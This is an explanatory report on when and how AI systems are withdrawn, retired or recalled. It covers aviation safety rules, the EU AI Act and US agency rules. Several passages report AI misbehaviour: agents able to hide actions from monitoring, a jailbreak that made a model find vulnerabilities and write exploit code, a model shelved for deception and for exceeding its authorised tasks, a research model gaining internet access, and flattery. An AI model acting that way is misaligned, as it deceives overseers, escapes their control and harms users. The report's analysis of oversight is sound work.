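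According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the groups had not verified the repairs.

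### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a US government order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

In the toolkit's terms, this was a limit on users, but Anthropic cut off everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to the order taking effect immediately when the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that a developer can restrict a group only if it can identify the members, which is especially hard when they reach the model through another company's product. A developer that wants to keep this milder option therefore has to be able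 to identify its customers in advance.

Anthropic's other models remained available as a fallback. Vercel, a software company that had offered Fable 5 through its own service, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when the model would return. Without a return date, a business that relied on the model needs to have already tested its product on another one.

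The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

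Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company ran these comparisons itself. It also said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. There is therefore less public evidence for the government's side.

The two sides may have disagreed about what to measure. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that were already available. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model greatly disrupts its users' work and protects few people. But a purely relative standard can let safety erode gradually, as a series of small software updates can. If each new model may help attackers slightly more than existing models do, each release raises the baseline for the next. A developer can limit this by also setting an absolute cap on the help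 that any of its models may give.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, some US organisations received approval to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after suspending it.

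In effect, the suspension would end when the government consented. Anthropic does not mention, in either of its accounts, a test result that it knew in advance would end the suspension. Among other things, the company also committed to give government testers early access to some new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly.

A drawback of the repair is that the new classifier flags more harmless programming requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will then flag about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Sending flagged requests to an older model makes these errors much less disruptive than refusing the requests would.

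Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't say what score would justify withdrawing a model, so applying the scale would not yet have settled the dispute over Fable 5.

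### Declining to release a model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to exceeding its authorised tasks. Customers lost nothing they were already using, so OpenAI did not need a rollback or a fallback. The case is a non-deployment, like the hospital model that never entered clinical use.

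Declining to release a model delays any benefits it would bring, but it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. A developer can therefore stop a release on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model already in use.

### Do written thresholds match the real reasons?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity. A model that crosses a threshold is subject to stricter precautions but may still be released. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier model, Astra, was the first that OpenAI planned to release despite its meeting the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

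That threshold did help to slow OpenAI's work in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: early evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and a July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Fortune reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

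In the other cases, the companies' explanations don't refer to a capability threshold:

| Action | Reason | Part played by a published capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | The model flattered users | None mentioned |
| Pause of the long-horizon model, 2026 | Unwanted actions that release tests had missed | None mentioned |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Government order after a reported jailbreak | None mentioned |
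| Pause of a large training run, summer 2026 | The July attack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | One of two reasons |
| Pause in training, September 2026 | A research model gained internet access | None mentioned |

A plan based only on capability thresholds would have given staff little guidance in most of these cases. However, they are only a small public selection, and a threshold may also prevent incidents that outsiders never hear about.

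Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reason resembles the coordination problem that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023, in which a careful company puts itself at a disadvantage by stopping while others continue. If a pause only lets a less careful company take the lead, it may not make anyone safer. But a condition that depends on competitors is harder for outsiders to check, and companies in a close race could all conclude that they are not far enough ahead to stop. The pledge also concerned developing new models. A company can withdraw a faulty product without pausing its research, so the change is not evidence that Anthropic would keep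 such a product on sale.

### Slow decline

Capability thresholds trigger action when a model becomes too capable, but a model can become less accurate or more flattering without approaching one. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that the safety tests able to block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track overall progress. Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults made answers worse without making the models more dangerous, so a capability threshold would not have detected them either.

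Two arguments support keeping the frameworks narrow. A catastrophe may be impossible to undo, and a company normally has a commercial reason to fix a product that works badly. The second argument doesn't hold for flattery, because users may reward the company for it.

In April 2025, just before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave deception a lower priority in its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and said that the risk was hard to measure before release. The GPT-4o case supports the point about measurement. But terms of service would not have helped in that case, because they restrict what users do and these users had done nothing wrong.

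OpenAI's new release criteria cover much more than capabilities, but they apply only when it releases an update. They don't help if the model stays the same while the world changes, and they can miss bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and a slight rise in flattery with each could have passed unnoticed. A test against a fixed reference version would reveal the total rise, and OpenAI could run it monthly, even with no update to release.

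### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these withdrawals were possible because the developer controlled access to the model. When customers use a model over the internet, it runs on servers operated by the developer or its partners, so the developer can change or stop the service for everyone. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because anyone with suitable computers can then download them and run the model themselves.

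The developer can still remove the download page, change the licence for future users or publish a repaired version. None of this changes the copies people already have. The developer may not know who holds them, and the holders can modify them, rename them and pass them on. If 100,000 people download a model and 99% delete it when the developer asks, any of the remaining 1,000 can publish it again. A safety filter on the developer's servers doesn't help either, because a copy runs without it.

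O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude models with published weights from their framework, and call restrictions on them largely unenforceable. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them. Sharing weights with a few business partners is less risky if the contract requires them to carry out a withdrawal, but the developer then depends on their security as well as its own.

Large-scale use is easier to stop than private use. Most large deployments run in cloud companies' data centres, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies help detect harmful uses, identify the customer and shut the model down. The companies would need to know who rents their computers, and investigators might still struggle to trace an incident to a particular customer. These measures would not stop a small group that runs the model on its own machines.

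Published weights can also force a developer to withdraw a different model. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use it to develop ways around a second company's safeguards. The second company can't disable the leaked model, so it takes its own model off the market until it has trained better defences.

For users, the same permanence can be an advantage. A hospital with its own copy of a model would not have lost it overnight, as Fable 5's users did, and it can keep an old version to roll back to for as long as it likes. But the hospital must find and install fixes itself, because the developer can't update that copy remotely.

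Publishing a model's weights is one of the few decisions in AI with a point of commitment as sharp as V1, the speed beyond which a pilot must continue a takeoff. A developer could first offer the model only over the internet, wait at least as long as it expects serious faults to take to appear, and then publish the weights. Even a long wait would not reveal everything, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, people can discover ways to make a model more capable long after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. By then the developer could no longer withdraw the weights.

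## When must a system that still runs be retired?

Most of the withdrawals in the last section followed a sudden event, such as a government order or a burst of bad behaviour, but an ageing system may never have one. It produces answers every day, staff know its quirks, and keeping it for another year always looks easier than replacing it. Aircraft operators have a similar problem with parts that look sound but have flown for a long time. Depending on the part, they retire it at a fixed age, when an inspection finds a fault, or when the evidence that it is safe runs out.

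### Safe life: a fixed retirement age

The disks in a jet engine hold the blades and spin at high speed. Every flight loads and unloads the metal, and eventually a crack starts. Under the FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2022), manufacturers must set a maximum number of flight cycles for each part whose failure would probably be hazardous. For rotating parts, the FAA (2022) defines this limit as the smallest number of cycles that would start a crack about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep. Engineers call this a safe-life rule because the part leaves service at that limit whatever its condition.

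*Engine Component Retirement for Cause* (Harris, 1987) reports that the US Air Force traditionally set the limit at the age when one disk in 1,000 would have started such a crack. For one compressor disk in the F100, the engine of the F-15 and F-16 fighters, the limit was about 5,000 cycles, or roughly ten years of flying. The Air Force therefore discarded 999 sound disks at this age for every cracked one.

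Retiring engine disks at a calculated age is wasteful, but it doesn't depend on anyone finding a crack. The calculation assumes a properly made disk, so a retirement age gives little protection against a part that was defective from the start. The FAA blames manufacturing flaws in engine disks for several fatal accidents, including those at Sioux City in 1989 and Pensacola in 1996.

For AI, the equivalent is an expiry date on validation. The hospital might decide to stop using its ranking model after two years unless somebody validates it again. The evidence that version 3 is safe comes from particular patients, treatments and equipment, and it becomes less relevant to current patients as these change, even though software does not wear out and version 3 still gives the same output for the same input.

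*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022), the best-known study of model ageing, tested four kinds of model on 32 datasets. Most model-dataset pairings got worse with age, but in different ways. In some, the error grew no faster than linearly and occasionally shrank again. In others, it rose explosively even though the data had changed only moderately and predictably. In a third group, performance became harder to predict. A two-year expiry date might therefore be needlessly early for a model in the first group and far too late for one in the second.

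Later research, such as the Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues and the retraining experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues, has focused more on detecting a decline in performance and choosing how to respond. Neither study supports a standard retirement age for models.

The hospital would find it hard to justify a calculated retirement age. The Air Force programme examined about 580 metal specimens to learn how flaws affect the start of cracks, whereas the hospital has one model with one history. Its two-year limit would be a judgment rather than a calculated one-in-1,000 limit. The date is still useful because somebody must renew the evidence by then, even if no alarm has gone off.

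### Retirement for cause: inspect, then decide

In the 1980s, the Air Force stopped discarding many F100 parts at a fixed age. Under retirement for cause, a disk that reaches its old limit goes to inspectors, who return it to service if they find no crack. The time until the next inspection comes from a simple division:

service interval = cycles for the largest crack inspectors might miss to cause failure ÷ safety margin

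Suppose a crack just too small for inspectors to find would break an engine disk after 8,000 cycles. With a safety margin of two, the disk must return for inspection after 4,000 cycles, which is also the actual interval for the upgraded core of the F100 engine. By then the crack will have grown, and inspectors have a second chance to find it before the disk breaks.

The method works because cracks grow more predictably than they start. In the programme's data, the number of cycles needed to start a crack varied by a factor of ten or more, while the number needed for it to grow to failure varied by a factor of only about two. Engineers therefore don't have to predict when a particular disk will crack, as long as they know that no crack can grow from too small to detect to large enough to break the disk between inspections.

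Harris projected that applying the new rule to 28 types of part would save $966 million from 1986 to 2006. In a simulation of 1,000 compressor disks, inspectors replaced three or four disks at each of the later inspections and made fewer than one error per inspection on average. The simulated probability of failure was at most 0.0003 in any interval. In a physical test, a retired disk ran for another 6,100 cycles. Engineers then deliberately damaged it, and it ran for 21,000 more cycles before a neighbouring disk failed. The retired disk had by then lasted more than six times its old limit, though Harris acknowledges that the programme tested too few components for full statistical proof.

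Inspection has its own costs. In an audit of Navy F-404 engines, the US Department of Defense estimated that inspecting parts could avoid $75.5 million of purchases but would save only $52.4 million overall. Harris expected the method to become the Air Force's standard procedure for all future engines, but a later article from the Air Force Materiel Command describes rotor parts that were still retired at 8,000 cycles, with at least seven and a half years of use left. Extending their lives often meant finding smaller flaws, which the article describes as a challenge.

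Sometimes inspection isn't worth doing. The Air Force expected to find so many cracks in the F100's older high-pressure turbines that it planned to replace them without inspecting them. An operator whose last four audits of an AI system each found a new serious fault might reasonably replace the system without another audit.

### What an inspection of AI requires

The AI equivalent is to keep using a system only while its measured performance remains acceptable. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find fractures in X-rays. The model normally misses 5% of fractures, and the hospital will tolerate a miss rate of up to 9%. Radiologists re-read a sample of images large enough to reveal a rise to 7%. If the miss rate never grows by more than a quarter of a point a month, it takes at least eight months to get from 7% to 9%. The hospital halves that for safety and audits every four months. If analysing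 the audit takes a month and switching the model off takes another, only six of the eight months are usable, so it must audit every three months.

To use this rule, the hospital must know what counts as a fault, have a test that finds it early, know how fast it can grow, and be able to act in time. The growth rate is usually the hardest to establish. Engineers have measured how cracks spread through each alloy, but nobody has a comparable law for models. The explosive declines that Vela and colleagues found would violate the quarter-point assumption, and so would a bad update that raises the miss rate to 12% overnight. Periodic audits suit slow decline, but the operator needs faster triggers for sudden changes.

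Some faults escape inspection altogether:

- **Rare faults.** If a fault affects one image in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The hospital would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.
- **Shared blind spots.** If the radiologists overlook the same faint fractures as the model, the audit will count those images as correct.
- **Outcomes that the model changes.** The hospital's ranking model has this problem, because nurses act on its warnings.
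- **A missing standard of comparison.** If the hospital no longer employs anyone who can read X-rays unaided, it has nobody to check the model against.

In these cases a series of clean audits is weak evidence of safety. Aviation has a separate rule for damage that inspectors can't reliably find.

### Limit of validity: when the evidence runs out

In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in flight. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the FAA's campaign against widespread fatigue damage to this accident. Such damage consists of many small cracks that together leave the structure too weak. According to the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), inspections don't reliably detect it, because the cracks start very small and may then join and grow so fast that the structure fails before the next inspection. The FAA also considers this damage certain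 in any aircraft that flies long enough.

Aircraft manufacturers must set a limit of validity, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as the number of flights or flight hours for which they have demonstrated that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. They must support this limit with at least tests and analysis, plus any available experience with old aircraft of similar design, including what engineers find when they take one apart. An airline may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the FAA has approved an extension.

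Suppose tests support 60,000 flights for a certain aircraft model. One aircraft has made 58,000 and makes 2,000 a year, so it must stop flying in a year, even if every inspection has been clean. The manufacturer then dismantles several old aircraft, runs further tests and convinces the FAA that the structure is sound up to 75,000 flights. The aircraft may now fly for another seven and a half years after the old limit because engineers know more about its structure, although the aircraft itself has not changed.

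The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement in 20 years. It put the cost at $3.6 million and the benefits at $4.8 million in present value, with most of the benefits coming from replacing emergency inspections with planned maintenance. The benefits figure left out any accidents the rule might prevent. If the retirement estimate was right, the rule mainly makes manufacturers gather new evidence before the old evidence stops applying, which is probably the best reason to copy it for AI.

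For the X-ray model, the limit could combine a date with a list of conditions, such as the scanners, age groups and software versions in the validation study. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating children, it has passed the limit and must either gather evidence that covers the new images or stop using the model for them. The same applies if monitoring or support ends, for example because the supplier stops fixing security flaws or the last radiologist able to audit the model leaves.

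Durham Constabulary, a British police force, used a model called HART to predict whether people would reoffend. According to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, the force stopped using it in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials, a campaign group, quotes the same reason but gives 2021 as the end date. The stated reason did not include a loss of accuracy.

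| Aviation rule | AI equivalent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe life | Validation expires on a set date | Works even if nobody notices a decline | The date is a guess, and a fault may be there from the start |
| Retirement for cause | Use continues while audits are good | Keeps good systems in service | Misses rare, sudden or hidden faults |
| Limit of validity | Use stops when conditions leave the tested range, or when monitoring or support ends | Doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for safety | Somebody must notice that conditions have changed |

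Operators should usually decide whether to retire a system based on its measured performance, as long as the measurements are trustworthy. They can set a date to check whether the measurements still are, and should retire the system if they aren't.

### A rule for retirement

These rules show when a system needs a decision, but a failed audit might lead to a repair instead of retirement. The operator should retire a system if either of these conditions holds:

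- no feasible repair brings it up to the absolute floor
- continued use costs more than the best replacement, including the cost of the transition.

A repair is feasible only if it can be finished by a set deadline, because engineers can nearly always suggest one more. The best replacement may be a newer model, a fixed rule or more staff. Money already spent on the old system shouldn't affect the decision, since keeping the system won't recover it.

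Suppose an old system costs $600,000 a year in repairs and errors. A replacement would cost $450,000 a year, plus a one-time $300,000 for installation, training and a period of running both systems.

| Planning period | Keep | Replace | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $600,000 | $750,000 | Keep, by $150,000 |
| 2 years | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | Equal |
| 3 years | $1,800,000 | $1,650,000 | Replace, by $150,000 |
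| 5 years | $3,000,000 | $2,550,000 | Replace, by $450,000 |

The break-even point is the one-off cost divided by the annual saving, which here is $300,000 ÷ $150,000, or two years. A manager who budgets one year at a time keeps the system, because replacing it would cost $150,000 more that year than keeping it. The comparison is the same every January, and after five such decisions the organisation has spent $450,000 more than if it had replaced the system at the start.

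An organisation may keep delaying the replacement for some time even as the old system's costs rise. If those costs grow by 10% a year, they don't pass $750,000 until the fourth year. By then the organisation has spent $336,000 more than it would have with the replacement.

The planning period should be as long as the operator expects to need the work done. For a clinic that will close in 18 months, keeping the old system costs $900,000 and replacing it costs $975,000, so the clinic should keep the old system. The estimates may be wrong. If the transition costs twice as much as planned, the break-even point moves to four years.

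Waiting can make sense when a better product is on the way. Suppose a product due next year will cost $350,000 a year to run, with the same transition cost. Over three years, waiting for it costs $1,600,000, which is $50,000 less than replacing the system now. But AI products improve so often that a manager could make this argument every year. A delay is easier to defend if the manager writes down which product they are waiting for and when it is due, and replaces the system anyway if the product hasn't arrived by then.

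The calculation also depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose customers pay for errors that make up $350,000 of the old system's $600,000 annual cost, but only $50,000 of the replacement's $450,000. The operator then pays $250,000 a year for the old system and would pay $400,000 for the new one, so replacement would never save the operator money, however long the planning period.

### Why cost can't excuse a breach of the floor

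Only the second condition is a comparison. If the hospital's ranking model falls below its floor of 70% and nobody can repair it, the hospital shouldn't keep it just to save $150,000 this year. The hospital would receive the saving while patients bore the risk. The price of a missed patient is also the least certain number in the calculation, and anyone who wants to can lower it until the result favors keeping the model.

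Cost can legitimately influence the minimum safety standard. The FAA compared costs and benefits when it wrote the limit-of-validity rule, but an airline can't repeat the comparison for each ageing aircraft and keep flying it if the result is favourable. The Air Force likewise weighed the cost of failures against the cost of frequent inspections when it chose its safety margin, but once inspectors found a crack in a disk, the disk had to be repaired or retired.

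The decision is harder when the fallback is worse than the failing model. Suppose the model now catches 68% of deteriorating patients and the nurses' paper score catches only 60%. If the hospital switched the model off tonight, staff would miss more patients. The hospital should still retire the model, but can keep it running for a few more weeks if an extra nursing round brings the combined result above 70%. The hospital needs to set an end date at the start, or the temporary arrangement will become permanent. If the combination can't reach 70% either, changing the software won't be enough, and the hospital may have to add staff or send some patients elsewhere.

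### What has ended use in practice

The sepsis model that Michigan's hospital switched off in 2020 came from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, and several hundred US hospitals used it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic overhauled the model after independent investigations revealed flaws. The second version used different inputs and predicted a different target, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. A hospital would do better to treat this version as a replacement, though Johnson and colleagues count it as a repair. Evidence about the first version is of little use in judging a model with new inputs and a new target.

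Zillow, a US property website, closed its home-buying programme for a purely commercial reason. It bought homes to resell, and relied partly on software to predict their prices. It announced the closure in November 2021, after reducing the value of the homes on its books by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Because Zillow itself lost money when its forecasts were wrong, the errors soon appeared in its accounts.

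Public agencies often don't pay for theirs. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told people that they had received too much in benefits, and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges, according to Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*. They collected 61 automated systems that government bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned, mostly by searching public sources and asking experts in 2020. Most cases had more than one cause:

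| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
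| Other | 5 |

Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into full use. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition. The remaining 12 systems ended during development or after a pilot. Among the 31 that had been in full use, critical media coverage played a part in 17 cases and a government review or legal challenge in 18.

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor. But an agency can doubt a system without having defined how well it should work, and the list has no category for missing a performance threshold set in advance. One of the closest cases to a planned inspection was in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which invited outside researchers to evaluate a system for predicting crime. Their review contributed to the state's decision not to go ahead with the system.

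Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics had campaigned against or that their owners had already abandoned. At the time of writing, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. The owner usually made the decision. When a system ended through courts or regulators, the process took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut people's care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

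Publicity could end a system's use much faster. Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after the Associated Press reported on a similar one. A US senator had contacted the department in between. Consumer products also ended sooner than systems that agencies used on people who might not know about them. Few owners explained their decisions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts influenced some decisions, but they couldn't confirm this from public records.

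Both studies probably overstate the role of pressure, because they relied on public sources. A system that a newspaper investigated is easy to find, while one that an operator quietly retired after a poor audit may leave no trace. The University of Wisconsin's crowding model, which its hospital retired because it was no longer needed, would have been easy to miss. Neither study includes the systems that stayed in use without complaint, so neither can show what share of ageing systems operators retire.

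The studies show that a system is harder to retire when other work depends on it. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into official decisions. When courts struck down systems that allocated care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. In the cost example, every spreadsheet, contract or staffing plan that comes to rely on the old system adds to the $300,000 transition cost. If that cost grows to $750,000, the break-even point moves from two years to five, even though the old system has not improved. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to limit such dependencies and to budget for a backup while the system is still in use.

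## Who can order an AI system withdrawn?

The owner of an AI system can withdraw it without anyone's permission. If the owner refuses, or doesn't know that anything is wrong, somebody else needs the power to stop the system. In the European Union, that power comes mainly from the AI Act. In the United States, it comes from several sources, including an instruction to government agencies, medical device rules and consumer protection law.

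### Who may stop a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as assessing loan applicants or choosing whom to hire, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

People at three levels must be able to stop such a system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing it can interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This works better for a warehouse cart than for a lending system, which has no safe state to halt in. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Article 20 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", if the provider has reason to think it breaches the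 Act.

Under the Act, a withdrawal stops the supply of a system to new customers, while a recall takes the system out of service, or disables it, where customers already have it. If a supplier has sold a loan-scoring model to 40 banks, a withdrawal prevents other banks from buying it but doesn't by itself switch it off at those 40.

### How a national authority can force a withdrawal

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, regulators that check products on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely and obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code. The procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* has four steps:

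1. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the authority finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days and may be shorter under other product laws.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system on its national market and notifies the other countries and the Commission.
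4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act bans outright, they have 30 days.

If another country objects to the measure, or the Commission thinks it is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults both sides and evaluates the measure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81 Union Safeguard Procedure*.

The 15 days begin only after the evaluation, and Article 79 sets no time limit for that. Suppose an authority takes 40 working days to evaluate a lender's model and the company then uses all 15. If the model approves 400 loans each working day, it will have approved 22,000 by the time it stops. This kind of procedure can deal with a company that won't act, but it is too slow to replace the lender's own triggers.

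### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Authorities' power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including the stop function and the provider's duty to act | 2 December 2027 |
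| The same duties for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Authorities can therefore already order an AI system withdrawn, but most of the duties they would enforce this way don't apply yet. Until December 2027, orders will probably concern banned practices or breaches of the transparency rules, such as missing labels on AI-generated images.

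No authority appears to have announced a withdrawal or recall under the Act by early October 2026, two months after the power took effect. The closest precedent comes from data protection law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month.

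The amendments also affect systems whose performance declines while their design stays the same. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly or it is for public authorities. The exemption extends to new copies of the same model. Suppose a private lender starts using a model in November 2027, and its error rate rises from 5% to 9% over three years because borrowers have changed. The duties still don't apply, because the model's design hasn't changed, but they probably will if the lender redesigns the model to repair it. The exemption spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives the lender a reason to delay the repair.

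### Can slow decline breach the Act?

For systems that the duties do cover, a slow decline in accuracy can be a breach. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If the instructions state 95% and an audit finds 91%, the authority can compare the two. But the provider chooses the stated figure and may set it low to avoid an order.

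An authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule. Under Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), it must require the company to remove a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. This could cover a model that still meets its stated accuracy but has become much worse for older people. The authority would first have to discover the decline. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans.

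### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. For example, a loan-scoring service built on a company's language model may be a high-risk system, with different rules from the model itself. Only the European Commission supervises the models. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

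The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request, but neither the Commission nor the developer can recall published weights.

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many systems built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI related to regulated products. National authorities still supervise most other organisations that use these systems.

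The AI Office has the same powers as a national authority to withdraw or recall a system, but it must first notify the national authority concerned. Before it formally finds a breach, it must give the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer binding commitments, which may end the case without a finding. If a company disobeys an order, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments.

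### The US rule for government agencies

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the federal government has a rule for when its own agencies must stop using an AI system. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

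The minimum practices are:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, with an independent review inside the agency
- continued monitoring, including for changes in the data or the context of use
- training for the people who operate the AI
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- human review and appeals for people affected
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

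An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI use that lacks the required risk-management practices. It must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and must end the use permanently if it can't adequately reduce the risks. A gradual decline in performance can therefore trigger the rule, but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

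An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems. It also doesn't give members of the public any rights, so a person harmed by a system that should have been stopped can't use the memorandum alone to make an agency comply.

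### What agencies stopped using

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. A few appeared to have missed it entirely. Others gave these results:

| Agency | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four high-impact uses retired or moved back to the pre-deployment stage | 90 deployed high-impact uses, with the compliance fields filled in |
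| Labor | Any non-compliant use paused or discontinued, number not given | One high-impact use |
| State | One high-impact use retired after a pilot | Two high-impact uses, without information on appeals |
| NASA | Uses that didn't meet the requirements, number not given | One high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
| General Services Administration | None | An inventory without risk levels |

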